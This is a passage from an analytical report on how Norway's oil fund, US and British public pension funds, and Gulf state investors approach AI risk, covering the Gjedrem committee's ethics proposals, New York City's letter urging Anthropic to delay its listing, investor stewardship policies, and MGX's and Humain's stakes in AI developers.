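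Ministers probably wanted both to protect the fund's returns and to avoid a conflict with the US government. These motives are hard to separate because more than half of the fund's investments are in the United States. If the US government froze or taxed those investments, returns would suffer far more than they would from selling Microsoft. Ministers who wanted to avoid a conflict could therefore still say truthfully that they were protecting pensions and public services.

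### What did the Gjedrem committee propose?

The committee, chaired by former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, delivered its report on 15 October 2026 as NOU 2026: 11, part of the series in which Norway publishes official inquiries. *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) summarises the main changes. It was published by NHH, the business school where one committee member is a professor.

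If the Council found a risk of serious ethical breaches, Norges Bank would normally first try to influence the company as a shareholder, and could still exclude it if that failed. The Council would remain independent and assess the risk, but it would no longer recommend a measure, and Norges Bank would choose one.

The bank could also let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones in some cases. This is a major change, because the ethical assessment previously excluded financial considerations. The committee's reason is that extensive exclusions could limit what the fund can invest in and weaken its long-term return, according to *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026).

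The bank would still publish its exclusions and the reasons for them. But according to Tollersrud (2026), in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, the Council's advice to the bank would be confidential. Outsiders might therefore never learn that the Council had found serious problems at a company the bank kept.

Most of the public argument was about a different proposal, which would let the fund invest in nuclear weapons producers from allied countries such as the United States, Britain and France. The Red Cross called this ethically indefensible. Stoltenberg, a former head of NATO, called it a paradox that Norway relies on these weapons for its defence while its fund can't invest in the companies that help make them.

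Gjedrem defended the report as a way to restore trust in the fund. He wanted the suspension lifted and every measure, including exclusion, made available again quickly. The committee said the fund has two ethical obligations, to provide for present and future generations and to avoid companies responsible for grave violations, and that the rules must balance them. It also argued that the rules should be used to assess companies, and that criticism of states should be left to diplomats. "The fund is not, has not been and shall not be an influence fund," Gjedrem said, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026, in Norwegian). He presumably meant political influence, since the committee's preferred measure is to influence companies.

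### Are the technology companies too big to exclude?

In the opinion article *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, Schjerva (2026), a consultant at the public affairs firm Rud Pedersen, made the sharpest criticism of how the report would treat technology companies. Schjerva objects to two things Norges Bank would have to consider before excluding a company.

One factor the committee would have Norges Bank consider is whether the fund could remain broad, global and diversified after excluding a company. Schjerva calls this "too big to exclude", because a company would become safer from exclusion as it grew. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla would benefit most. The committee doesn't say how large a company must be to gain this protection, so the bank would have wide discretion.

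The other factor is how strongly the company's home country might react. The committee's example is the American response to the Caterpillar decision. Schjerva objects that threats would then work. A government might never have to impose a tariff or restrict the fund's access to its market, as long as Norges Bank believed it would. Companies from powerful countries would gain a protection that companies from small countries lack.

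The effect would depend on how the bank used its discretion, and the diversification argument is weaker for one company than for several. Nvidia, the largest of the fund's five big technology holdings, made up about 2.7 percent of the fund in June 2026. Without it, the fund would still be broadly diversified, with shares in about 7,000 other companies. If the bank applied the same reasoning to all the large technology companies, as Stoltenberg feared, the fund would be noticeably less diversified.

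For newly listed AI developers, the second consideration matters more. The GPFG's stake in SpaceX, which owns xAI, made up only about 0.05 percent of the fund in June, so the GPFG could sell it and still be an index fund. But SpaceX launches satellites for the American military, and the American government might well object if the fund excluded the company.

Protecting companies from exclusion would also weaken engagement. A board has more reason to listen to the fund if it knows the fund may sell its shares and publish a damning explanation. The boards of the largest technology companies may soon know that this is very unlikely, which would leave NBIM relying on persuasion and a stake of a little over 1 percent.

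Martin Sandbu, a Financial Times commentator whom Tollersrud quotes, thinks the changes would invite more pressure on Norway from political interests at home and abroad. Oda Indgaard of the Greens predicted "complete ethical collapse" if parliament adopted them. The Conservatives called the report a good starting point, and the Progress Party welcomed giving the central bank more say (Norway's News in English, *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026).

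The government has not endorsed the report. Stoltenberg said the government would study the proposals, hold a broad debate and reach its conclusions only after a public consultation. Parliament will then consider the matter. Stoltenberg has also told LO, Norway's largest trade union confederation, that a new framework from 2027 will be based on UN and OECD standards for responsible business, according to LO (2026). The government does not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026, so the temporary rules still apply.

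### Could the old criteria have covered AI risk?

The old criteria would have covered some harm from AI. Under the human rights criterion, the Council handled cases about surveillance technology that enabled serious abuses and about violence that resulted from online hate speech. It could have treated an AI system the same way if the system helped a government hunt down dissidents. The Council's planned review of technology companies would have been partly about AI, since the UN report accused those companies of supplying AI to Israel.

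A catastrophe is harder to fit under the ethics rules. Suppose a developer's own tests show that its new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, and the developer releases it without extra safeguards. The rule on biological weapons applies to companies that develop or produce such weapons or their key components, which hardly describes a general-purpose model. The Council would have to use the last conduct criterion, "other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms."

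The Council could act before anyone had died, because the test was whether there was an unacceptable risk. It also had experience of taking precautions in cases about tropical rainforest, where it could find an unacceptable risk if the damage might be large or lasting, even if the authorities had approved the project. It could use similar reasoning about an AI developer that had broken no law.

But the Council would need to say which norm the developer had violated. It used international conventions as a reference point, and none specifies how a company must test an AI model before release. It would also need reliable information. Obtaining it is one of two difficulties that the Council says recur in most of its cases. A developer that published alarming test results would supply the evidence against itself, while a secretive rival might escape. Since 2021 the guidance has given more weight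 to a company's willingness to share information, which would reduce this unfairness somewhat.

The other recurring difficulty is whether the company was closely enough involved in the violation. If a terrorist used the model to make the virus, the terrorist would be directly responsible. An earlier review of the ethics rules said that the company's link to the violation could be looser when the violation was particularly serious and foreseeable. The attack would be serious, so the remaining question would be whether the developer should have foreseen it, and the test results might be enough to settle that.

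The Gjedrem committee's proposals could rule out this reasoning. According to Schjerva, a company would not normally be excluded for selling a generic product that a customer used for grave violations. This is sensible for a spreadsheet program or a truck, but a general-purpose AI model is also a generic product, and many of the worst harms it could cause would involve customers misusing it. A developer losing control of its own system would be a different case, because the harm would not come from a customer's misuse. The government did not mention AI in the committee's mandate, but it did describe large technology companies that supply both everyday software and products for weapons systems.

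Parliament could add a criterion for AI, but the fund's experience with climate suggests that the wording would matter a great deal. The climate and coal criteria both date from 2016. The coal criterion has numerical thresholds, such as 30 percent of a company's income from coal, and 65 companies were excluded under it at the end of 2025. The climate criterion refers only to unacceptable emissions, with no numerical threshold. Tveitdal reports that the bank has used it against four companies, all Canadian, and all before the 2022–25 climate plan. A criterion against "unacceptable AI risk" would probably be used just as rarely. The Council could apply a more specific rule, such as one against companies that release a model without the safeguards they promised after it crosses their own danger threshold.

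### Should the fund build Norwegian AI?

Haraldsen (2026), in *Kan Oljefondet bygge Norges KI-fremtid?*, takes up an idea from Ishita Barua's book *Techbros*, that the fund should invest at home for the long term in research, infrastructure and education, so that more of the value AI creates stays in Norway. Haraldsen asks whether Norway could do with AI what it did with oil. In the 1970s many people thought it impossible to bring oil and gas ashore by pipeline across the deep trench off the Norwegian coast, but politicians insisted, and Norwegian industry developed the technology and skills to do it.

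One commentator made this argument in November 2026, and the government has not adopted it. The rule that keeps the fund's investments abroad stops politicians from rewarding favoured companies. It also prevents the oil money from entering a small economy all at once, where it would push up wages, prices and the krone.

Norway can already spend the fund's money on AI through the state budget, where parliament could give more to AI research by giving less to something else. Direct investment by the fund would avoid that trade-off. But research grants and university places would bring the fund no shares or rent, so they would be public spending even if they were called investment.

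Data centres and AI companies might earn a return, but a large stake in a Norwegian AI developer would give the fund less reason to be cautious. Ministers who had promised voters a national AI industry would also have reason to want the developer's models released soon.

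## What have public pension funds done about AI risk?

At least one public pension official has asked a leading AI developer to change its plans because of catastrophic risk. In October 2026 Mark Levine, the comptroller who oversees New York City's pension funds, urged Anthropic to pause its stock market listing until it had dealt with dangers its own chief executive was describing. Anthropic went ahead with the listing about five weeks later. Several other public funds have taken up AI, but they have focused mainly on jobs, energy use, discrimination and board oversight.

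### The letter to Anthropic

Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reports that Levine wanted Anthropic to resolve concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development before an offering that could value it at $2 trillion. He wrote to chief executive Dario Amodei and cited Amodei's own warnings. Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow work on the most advanced models, according to Digital Journal's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026). Boursorama's *Risques de l'IA* (2026) reports that Levine also cited Amodei's concern that some models could become uncontrollable.

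The letter therefore concerned systemic AI risk, including loss of control and misuse. Levine also gave a financial reason, warning that a catastrophic safety incident after the listing could sharply lower the share price, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *纽约主计长因安全问题敦促Anthropic暂缓IPO计划* (2026).

A universal owner would worry more about the rest of its portfolio than about its stake in Anthropic. 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO* reports, citing CNBC, that the city had less than $10 million in Anthropic, held through private markets. BFM Bourse's *Le superviseur des fonds de pension des employés municipaux new-yorkais* puts the funds' total assets at $330 billion. If an AI catastrophe cut the value of those assets by a tenth, the funds would lose $33 billion, more than 3,000 times what they had invested in Anthropic. They were therefore close to universal-owner theory's ideal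 case of an owner that should want caution.

Levine had little bargaining power, though. Index funds would buy Anthropic's shares after the listing, so the company could expect some of the city's money however it replied. The city's funds could avoid buying only by departing from the index. If they bought just 0.1 percent of the $81.3 billion of shares that Anthropic sold in November, they would spend about $81 million, at least eight times their earlier stake.

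It is also unclear how much a pause would have improved safety. A company can train and release models without listing its shares, and Anthropic had raised $65 billion privately in May. Listing also gives pension funds some tools they lacked, such as regular financial disclosure and the chance to vote. The best argument for Levine's timing is that a company preparing to sell shares cares what large investors say in public, and may care less once it has the money. An offering of this size also pays for a lot of computing capacity, so a delay might have slowed development somewhat.

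Anthropic contacted Levine within days, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026), a machine-written digest of other reports, says that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the same access as an employee to assess its models' risks. In September, according to the same digest, Amodei had proposed outside auditors for the leading developers, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Anthropic was probably carrying out that plan and would have done so without the letter.

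Levine repeated his warning on 2 November and also complained about weakened shareholder rights, as the Emirati newspaper البيان's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026) reports. He had raised a similar objection about SpaceX, the owner of xAI, in a May letter to the company, written jointly with Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State comptroller, and Marcie Frost, the chief executive of CalPERS (NYC Comptroller, 2026). The three, whose funds together held more than $1 trillion, called the reported plan the most favourable to management that anyone had brought to American public markets at that scale. SpaceX listed in June with Musk still in control.

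The SpaceX letter was about who controls the company. Equal votes would have let shareholders demand precautions from xAI, but most outside shareholders at Meta and Alphabet opposed the AI proposals there in 2026.

### What do the funds ask of other companies?

Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), which compares what investors had published on AI by February 2026, found that none of the 25 largest US public pension funds mentioned AI in its voting policy. Majority Action is an American campaign group that files shareholder proposals, so it has an interest in showing that funds could do more. Pension Policy International's *US pension funds to target directors over AI oversight failings* counts three smaller American funds that added AI to their voting policies, including San Francisco's, with $33 billion, and Vermont's, with $7 billion. Together those two are about an eighth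 the size of New York City's funds.

| Fund | What it asks for | Harms it mentions |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Employees' Retirement System | A clear account of the board's role in AI and of how directors keep up with it | Material harm to shareholders |
| Vermont Pension Investment Commission | The same, alongside cybersecurity | Bias, unfairness, loss of company value |
| CalSTRS (California teachers) | Talks with 18 companies in 2025 about AI's effects on their workforce | Job losses; coal plants that stay open to power data centres |
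| Connecticut Retirement Plans and Trust Funds | Information on how companies use AI and what it does to jobs | Job losses |
| Railpen (British railway workers) | Board accountability, risk management and transparency | Discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy, emissions, job losses |
| New York City's funds, through Levine | A pause in Anthropic's listing | Loss of control, misuse, a catastrophic incident |

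Only the New York request in this table names a developer of advanced models. The companies CalSTRS spoke to about jobs were in fields such as retail, restaurants and healthcare, which use AI but don't build the most capable systems. It makes sense to ask these companies about jobs, but not about whether a new model could help someone make a virus.

San Francisco's policy is also reactive. The fund will generally not vote over a company's AI oversight unless there has been a material incident. It may then oppose the responsible directors if poor oversight has caused "material harm to shareholders" and the board's response is inadequate. Vermont decides case by case, but it also waits until shareholders have been harmed.

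Railpen's 2025 policy treats harm to society as a reason to act in itself. The fund will consider voting against the director responsible for AI if there is "egregious social impact" and inadequate governance. Suppose criminals use a developer's model to shut down a hospital network and patients die, but the developer's shares go up that month because the model sells well. Railpen's policy might lead it to oppose the director, while San Francisco's would not lead it to oppose anyone, because the developer's shareholders have lost nothing.

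Suppose the developer finds the danger in its own tests before release, and the board approves the release anyway. Even Railpen's condition for opposing a director wouldn't be met, because nobody has been hurt yet. A fund that wants to prevent a catastrophe would have to act on the test results. It could, for instance, announce that it will oppose directors who approve a model without the safeguards their company had promised for models that dangerous.

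Railpen has since built two frameworks for judging companies. It developed the first with the consultancy Chronos Sustainability and presented it in *Achieving effective AI governance*. The second, on how to assess companies' exposure to AI and their governance of it, followed in September 2026. Under its voting policy, Railpen will also consider supporting shareholder proposals on AI, including ones about board oversight and misinformation.

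More funds may soon need to decide their own position on AI risk. Small funds have often voted by a standard policy that an advisory firm writes for many clients. According to Majority Action, Glass Lewis will stop issuing its standard guidelines after the 2026 season and help clients write their own. Some managers are also replacing advisers with AI systems that recommend how to vote. Majority Action warns that a system trained on past votes and on the finances of single companies may be poor at recognising risks to the whole market. Such a system could then determine how a fund with no policy on AI catastrophe votes on the subject, based on the past votes of investors who never considered it.

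### Agreements and a coalition

Investors have won some concessions on AI, though mostly from companies that don't build the most advanced models. In *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Makinde and Lee count about 55 AI proposals that shareholders filed in the United States and Canada in 2024 and 2025. Human rights was the most common theme, with 14 proposals. Makinde and Lee work for SHARE, a Canadian non-profit that talks to companies on behalf of investors.

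The AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, struck the clearest bargains. Its unions represent many of the teachers and other public employees in these pension funds. It asked several companies to publish a report on how they use AI, what role the board plays and which ethical guidelines they follow. The request went to a vote at two companies in 2024, winning 43.3 percent at Netflix and 37.5 percent at Apple. The federation withdrew it at Disney and Comcast after reaching an agreement with each company. A withdrawal can suit both sides, because the company avoids an embarrassing result and the shareholder gets something that even a majority vote could not have guaranteed.

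SHARE's own talks with companies led some of them to change their rules. Open Text, a Canadian software company, amended its audit committee's charter to make the committee explicitly responsible for overseeing AI risks. Lightspeed Commerce, which sells payment and shop software, made similar changes. Kinaxis, Open Text and Cognizant strengthened their commitments on AI and human rights. In 2026, shareholders of Alphabet, a leading AI developer, requested a change much like Open Text's charter amendment, but the proposal won less than 4 percent of the vote.

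SHARE was also behind the 2025 proposal asking for an assessment of how Alphabet's AI-driven advertising affects human rights. A Danish pension fund and its co-filers presented the proposal at the meeting. According to Makinde and Lee, it won 14.3 percent of all votes and 37.7 percent of independent shareholders' votes.

The largest joint effort is the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, convened by the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on their social effects. In the Alliance's *Investor Statement on Ethical AI*, investors with more than $6.9 trillion in assets under management or advice noted that only 20 of 150 digital technology companies had published principles for ethical AI. The coalition began talking to companies in September 2022.

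The coalition published a second statement on 29 February 2024, announced in the World Benchmarking Alliance's *WBA, investors and civil society call on tech companies* (2024). It asked companies for ethical principles for AI, strong oversight, an account of how they apply the principles to particular products, and assessments of AI's effects, especially on human rights. The investors also planned to extend their talks to 200 companies. By 2025, the coalition had 64 investors and 14 civil society groups. Commercial asset managers, including Amundi and Fidelity International, lead the coalition, so its record is only indirect evidence of what public pension funds have done.

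The coalition's 2025 progress report, which Makinde and Lee quote, found "a clear uptick" in the number of companies that disclosed principles, and some companies acknowledged that the coalition had caused or hastened their decision to publish. This is better evidence of influence than most investor campaigns can offer. NBIM's climate study, for example, had to infer the fund's influence from comparisons with other companies. But many companies would probably have published something anyway, because ChatGPT drew boards' attention to AI and the European Union passed its AI Act during the same years.

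Principles are also the easiest of the coalition's requests to meet, since a developer can publish a commitment to safety and fairness without delaying any product. The requests for oversight and impact assessments would be harder to meet. A human rights assessment could in theory cover a model's usefulness to terrorists, since a mass killing violates the right to life, but investors seem to have had other harms in mind. Makinde and Lee list jobs, intellectual property, productivity, climate change and "control of technologies" among the AI issues that could affect whole portfolios. The last could mean control of AI systems themselves, or just which companies and countries own them.

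### Stakes that pension members never see

New York City acquired its stake in Anthropic through private markets, and many other public funds have invested in AI developers the same way. A pension fund commits money to a venture capital or private equity fund as a limited partner, which supplies capital but doesn't choose the investments. The general partner, the firm that runs the fund, chooses them and usually contributes less than 5 percent of the money. If the general partner buys shares in Anthropic for the fund, the pension fund indirectly owns a small part of the company.

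The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future* reports that at least 79 public and 103 private pension funds have financed companies on a list of 32 that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The analysis, by several campaign groups, concerns the military use of generative AI. It covers unreliable output, reckless escalation and mass surveillance, and mentions misalignment only in passing. The count gives little indication of how much money each fund has at stake.

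These pension funds can't file or vote on shareholder proposals at the developer, because the general partner holds the shares. They have more influence before they commit their money. Limited partners routinely negotiate fees and lists of forbidden investments, often in a side letter (a separate agreement with one investor). The campaign groups want pension funds to use such agreements to require reports on military uses and human rights. A fund concerned about catastrophe could also use them to ask for evidence that a developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities and lets outsiders check the results.

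A successful venture firm can usually find other investors, so a pension fund that insists on unusual terms may lose the chance to invest. The campaign groups answer that investors have reason to avoid a firm that refuses basic safeguards, and that norms will shift if several investors ask for them at once. This is the free-rider problem again, because the first pension fund to ask risks losing a profitable investment.

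Public pension funds can profit heavily from owning AI companies. Hornstein reported in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the biggest American public plans stood to gain from Anthropic's listing. A relatively large stake in one developer would give such a fund less reason to be cautious.

### How does a pension fund differ from a sovereign fund?

The law generally requires a pension fund's trustees to act in the interest of its named beneficiaries, so the fund's purpose is clearer than that of many sovereign funds. This duty may also explain pension funds' attention to jobs. CalSTRS members are teachers whose contributions help finance the fund, so a technology that replaced many workers would concern them both as employees and as future pensioners.

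Members or voters may also choose the people in charge. Levine, who is elected, can speak more freely than the managers of Norway's fund. He told an interviewer in February 2026 that he would "link arms" with state treasurers to pressure American companies (*NYC Comptroller on corporate stewardship escalation, Israel bonds re-entry*, 2026). The risk is that an elected official has more reason to write a letter that makes headlines than to spend years in private meetings. A developer can also wait for the next election, since the next comptroller may have other priorities.

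Many public pension funds also own less than they have promised to pay. For example, a fund might have $80 billion in assets and pension promises worth $100 billion today, with the value of the promises growing by 6 percent a year. If we ignore contributions and payments, the promises would be worth $179 billion in ten years. The fund's investments would have to earn 8.4 percent a year to match that, compared with 6 percent if the fund had no deficit. Trustees in that position will find it hard to give up the returns from AI, because they would otherwise have to ask taxpayers or members for more money.

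A deficit also makes a crash more dangerous, since the fund has no surplus to absorb the losses. But where the law guarantees pensions, trustees can be too willing to take risks, because taxpayers bear most of the loss if a risky strategy fails, and success spares everyone an unpopular increase in contributions. Trustees will also be reluctant to slow AI down if they share other investors' high expectations of it. Majority Action cites a survey of 800 institutional investors with more than $17 trillion, in which 96 percent were investing in AI-related opportunities and 75 percent expected a "profound increase in economic productivity" within a decade.

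American funds face political pressure as well. Majority Action blames the slow progress of AI stewardship in the United States partly on regulators' and legislators' hostile scrutiny of environmental and social investing, and on narrower readings of fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act for beneficiaries. Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026) reports that the largest private managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, have also pulled back from environmental and social proposals, which leaves a pension fund with fewer allies when it supports one.

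This pressure probably affects how funds describe AI risk. A policy about harm to shareholders is easier to defend in court or before a legislature than one about harm to society, even if the trustees care about both. Levine's warning about Anthropic's share price was easier to defend for the same reason. The universal owner's argument is also financial, but a trustee who used it would have to explain why a fund should accept a lower return from one company to help avoid a catastrophe whose probability nobody can measure.

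Majority Action hopes that AI laws in California, New York, Colorado and Illinois will help, because a fund can ask whether a company obeys the law without seeming to pursue a social cause. But in an executive order of December 2025, according to Makinde and Lee, President Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. European funds have a firmer basis in the EU's AI Act and in broader definitions of fiduciary duty, and Majority Action says this is why Railpen and NBIM have more detailed policies.

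American politics affects some funds more than others. An official who answers to New York City's voters has less to fear from opponents of social investing than fund trustees do in a state where those opponents control the legislature.

### What do savers want?

Trustees would be in a much stronger legal position if the people whose money is at stake clearly asked for more caution. PensionBee, a private pension provider in Britain, surveyed its customers about AI. According to *Shareholders of tech giants fail to address concerns over AI* in Actuarial Post, 72 percent thought shareholders should use their votes to influence how technology companies use AI. PensionBee also asked about particular proposals, apparently those on the 2024 ballots. The last column of the table below gives Makinde and Lee's figures for independent shareholders.

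| Proposal | PensionBee customers in favour | All votes in favour | Independent votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: report on the risks of generative AI | 68 percent | 17 percent | 53.6 percent |
| Alphabet: report on the risks of generative AI | 68 percent | 18 percent | 45.7 percent |
| Amazon: committee of independent directors on AI risk | 45 percent | 10 percent | – |

PensionBee concludes that shareholders disagree with savers. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders' extra votes account for most of the difference. The gap between shareholders and savers at Meta is 51 percentage points if we count every vote, but about 14 if we count only independent shareholders. At Alphabet it falls from 50 points to about 22. No founder holds a majority of the votes at Amazon, so its 35-point gap is better evidence that institutions vote differently from how savers would.

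The survey is still weak evidence. The published account doesn't include the number of respondents or the wording of the questions, and people would answer "Should companies report on the risks of AI?" differently from "Should shareholders overrule the board?" Customers who answer a pension company's survey may also care more about these issues than other savers do, and they are not members of a public fund. Because the proposals concerned misinformation and board oversight, we can't tell from their answers whether they would support a request to delay a dangerous model.

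The reported questions also included no cost. Most people will agree to a safety report that costs them nothing. A public fund that wanted its members' permission to act on catastrophic risk could ask whether they would accept a 1 percent smaller pension to lower the chance of a disaster, and how much that chance would have to fall to make it worthwhile.

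## What are the Gulf funds buying when they invest in AI developers?

Most pension funds own AI developers through an index or an externally managed venture fund, whereas the Gulf's state funds chose their developers individually. Some of the Gulf funds' purchases look like ordinary financial investments. Others are part of a wider deal in which the state also gets data centres at home and permission to import American chips. If a developer slows down for safety reasons, a fund that made an ordinary investment loses money only on its shares, but a state with a wider deal may also lose a data-centre tenant and fall behind on its national plan.

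### Who owns what

Developers raise money in rounds, most of which they label with letters, and news reports usually give the size of the whole round. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investor, helped lead OpenAI's $122 billion round in March 2026, but nobody has published how much of that it supplied. The table below therefore has a separate column for what each fund paid. The months of MGX's rounds come from Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026), the dates of Qatar's Anthropic purchases from Darasha, and most of the xAI entries from Hancock.

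| State fund | Developer | Purchase | Date | What the fund paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI | Earlier rounds, including one at a $300 billion valuation | up to 2025 | Not public |
| MGX | OpenAI | $122 billion round, as co-leader | March 2026 | Not public |
| MGX | Anthropic | $30 billion round (Series G), as co-leader | February 2026 | Not public |
| MGX | Anthropic | $65 billion round (Series H) | May 2026 | Not public |
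| MGX | Anthropic | More shares in the stock market listing | November 2026 | Not public |
| MGX | xAI | $20 billion round (Series E) | January 2026 | Not public |
| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | Shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX | 2024 | About $500 million |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | Anthropic | Series F, G and H | September 2025, February and May 2026 | Not public |
| QIA | xAI | Series C | December 2024 | Not public |
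| Oman Investment Authority | xAI | Series C | December 2024 | Not public |
| Public Investment Fund (PIF, Saudi Arabia), through Humain | xAI | Series E | early 2026 | $3 billion |
| PIF | SpaceX, owner of xAI | Order for shares in the listing | June 2026 | Ordered $1–5 billion |
| Kuwait Investment Authority | SpaceX | Order for shares in the listing | June 2026 | Ordered $1–5 billion |

The xAI stakes became SpaceX shares when the two companies merged in February 2026. The last two rows show only orders, which *SpaceX IPO遭中东资本疯抢* (杨, 2026) attributes to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Investors ordered far more shares than SpaceX was selling, so both funds may have received much less than they ordered. *Gulf Investors Shape Wall Street's Biggest-Ever IPO* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) calls Gulf investors the "backbone" of the offering. That seems exaggerated for these two funds, since filling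 their orders completely would have given them between 3 and 13 percent of the $75 billion of shares on sale.

Some Gulf owners are companies, not state funds. Kingdom Holding, the investment company of the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal, bought into xAI in the same round as Qatar and Oman. The distinction isn't absolute, because PIF also has an indirect interest in SpaceX through Kingdom Holding. Two Abu Dhabi companies, International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi Holding, came to own part of an AI developer through their 2022 investments in SpaceX, a rocket company.

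Qatar's stake in Anthropic is probably smaller than MGX's. Anthropic (2025) named QIA as a significant investor in its Series F round. Anthropic (2026) lists MGX and Singapore's Temasek as significant investors in its May 2026 round but does not list QIA, although Darasha reports that QIA took part.

Anthropic's listing gives the first public indication of the size of MGX's holding. At the first day's closing price of $97.17 a share, MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion, according to its spokesperson, which would make it one of the largest institutional investors in the company, excluding founders and strategic partners (界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026)). *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) puts the whole company's value at the close at $1.27 trillion. Since a stake must be worth more than the gain on it, MGX owned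 at least 1.6 percent of Anthropic. That minimum is slightly more than the share Norway's fund owns of Nvidia or Microsoft.

### What kind of investor is MGX?

Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, a government body, established MGX in March 2024 with G42 and Mubadala as founding partners, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. MGX's stated focus is "accelerating the development and adoption of artificial intelligence and advanced technologies" in the UAE and worldwide.

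MGX shares leaders with the rest of the state's AI programme. Its chair, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and national security adviser, and also chairs G42. The board includes Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, and Peng Xiao, who runs G42. Semafor reports that MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, previously ran Mubadala's direct investments.

Unlike a traditional Gulf sovereign fund, MGX raises much of its money from outsiders. The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026) reports that the firm's first fund, MGX Fund I, passed its $45 billion target with money from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. 卜's *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资* reports that the investors include other sovereign funds and pension funds and that, according to its sources, Abu Dhabi had never before raised outside capital on this scale. MGX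 wants to manage more than $100 billion in all, and 金融界's *斩获490亿美元！阿布扎比MGX打造史上最大AI基金之一，加码模型与算力投资* (2026) reports that it plans to invest up to $10 billion a year.

This makes MGX a mixture of state fund and private equity firm. Its outside investors presumably joined to make money, and they would object if it overpaid for an AI stake to please the government. They may also shorten its investment horizon, whereas universal ownership theory relies on owners who can wait for decades. Investment funds of this type usually sell their holdings and return the money within about ten years, and in October 2026 MGX's board discussed using some of its investments to give investors cash early, Al Bayan reported.

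The fund's own holdings range from AI models to the data centres that run them. Reddy reports that Fund I had invested in 14 companies by July. *UAE Fund MGX Quietly Becomes One of the Biggest Data Center Financiers* (Kruppa and Gardizy) reports that MGX was due to become the largest shareholder in Aligned Data Centers, one of the biggest US data centre operators, after a $40 billion sale. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX and its partners have since completed the purchase and committed another $5 billion to expanding the business. In France, MGX is planning up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity with a French state bank and the French AI developer Mistral, which will get priority access. MGX has also joined the private equity firm Silver Lake in buying 51 percent of Altera, which makes programmable chips.

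According to Sharjah24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026), MGX's portfolio companies expected to have contracts for more than 8 gigawatts of data centre capacity by the end of 2026. That is roughly the output of eight large nuclear reactors. MGX therefore makes money from AI developers both through its shares in them and through the computing capacity they need.

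### Humain's deal with xAI, step by step

Humain is Saudi Arabia's closest equivalent, though it is more an operating company than an investment fund. PIF owns it, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched it in May 2025 and chairs it. It builds data centres, develops Arabic language models and sells AI services, and it sometimes buys shares in other AI companies. Its $3 billion stake in xAI is the clearest case of a Gulf state buying shares and computing capacity from the same partner.

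The data centre deal came first, in November 2025, when Humain and xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt site in Saudi Arabia during the crown prince's visit to Washington. Saudi Arabia also raised its promised investments in the United States from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion. In the same week, the US Commerce Department authorised Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, on condition that it met strict security and reporting requirements. G42 got permission to buy the same number.

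The share purchase followed within about three months, when Humain put $3 billion into xAI's $20 billion funding round. Humain said in its press release that the investment "builds on" the data centre partnership, and described itself as both a "strategic development partner" and an investor. SpaceX then bought xAI, and Humain's stake became SpaceX shares. By June, PIF was ordering more shares in SpaceX's listing.

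Each side got something that a shareholder on the stock exchange can't offer or obtain. xAI got cash and a place with plenty of energy to run its models, while Humain got shares and a famous tenant for its data centre. The press release doesn't show that either deal was a condition of the other, but Humain presents them as parts of one relationship. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, gave a more conventional explanation, quoted by IT-Online, praising xAI's long-term vision, technical excellence and execution.

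The first chip licence would cover only a small part of such a site. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, 35,000 of them would use 70 megawatts, about a seventh of the planned 500. To fill the site, Humain, or xAI if it supplied the chips, would need permission for about 215,000 more of them. So the Saudi state has to stay on good terms with Washington for years after signing the contract. If Humain asked xAI to hold back a model, it would be challenging its own tenant, and possibly the government that decides on its next licence.

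### The Emirati version is spread over several companies

The UAE has a similar package, but different companies hold the shares and build the data centres. In March 2025, the White House announced that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That May, the two governments agreed on an AI partnership and a campus in Abu Dhabi with up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. The UAE also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

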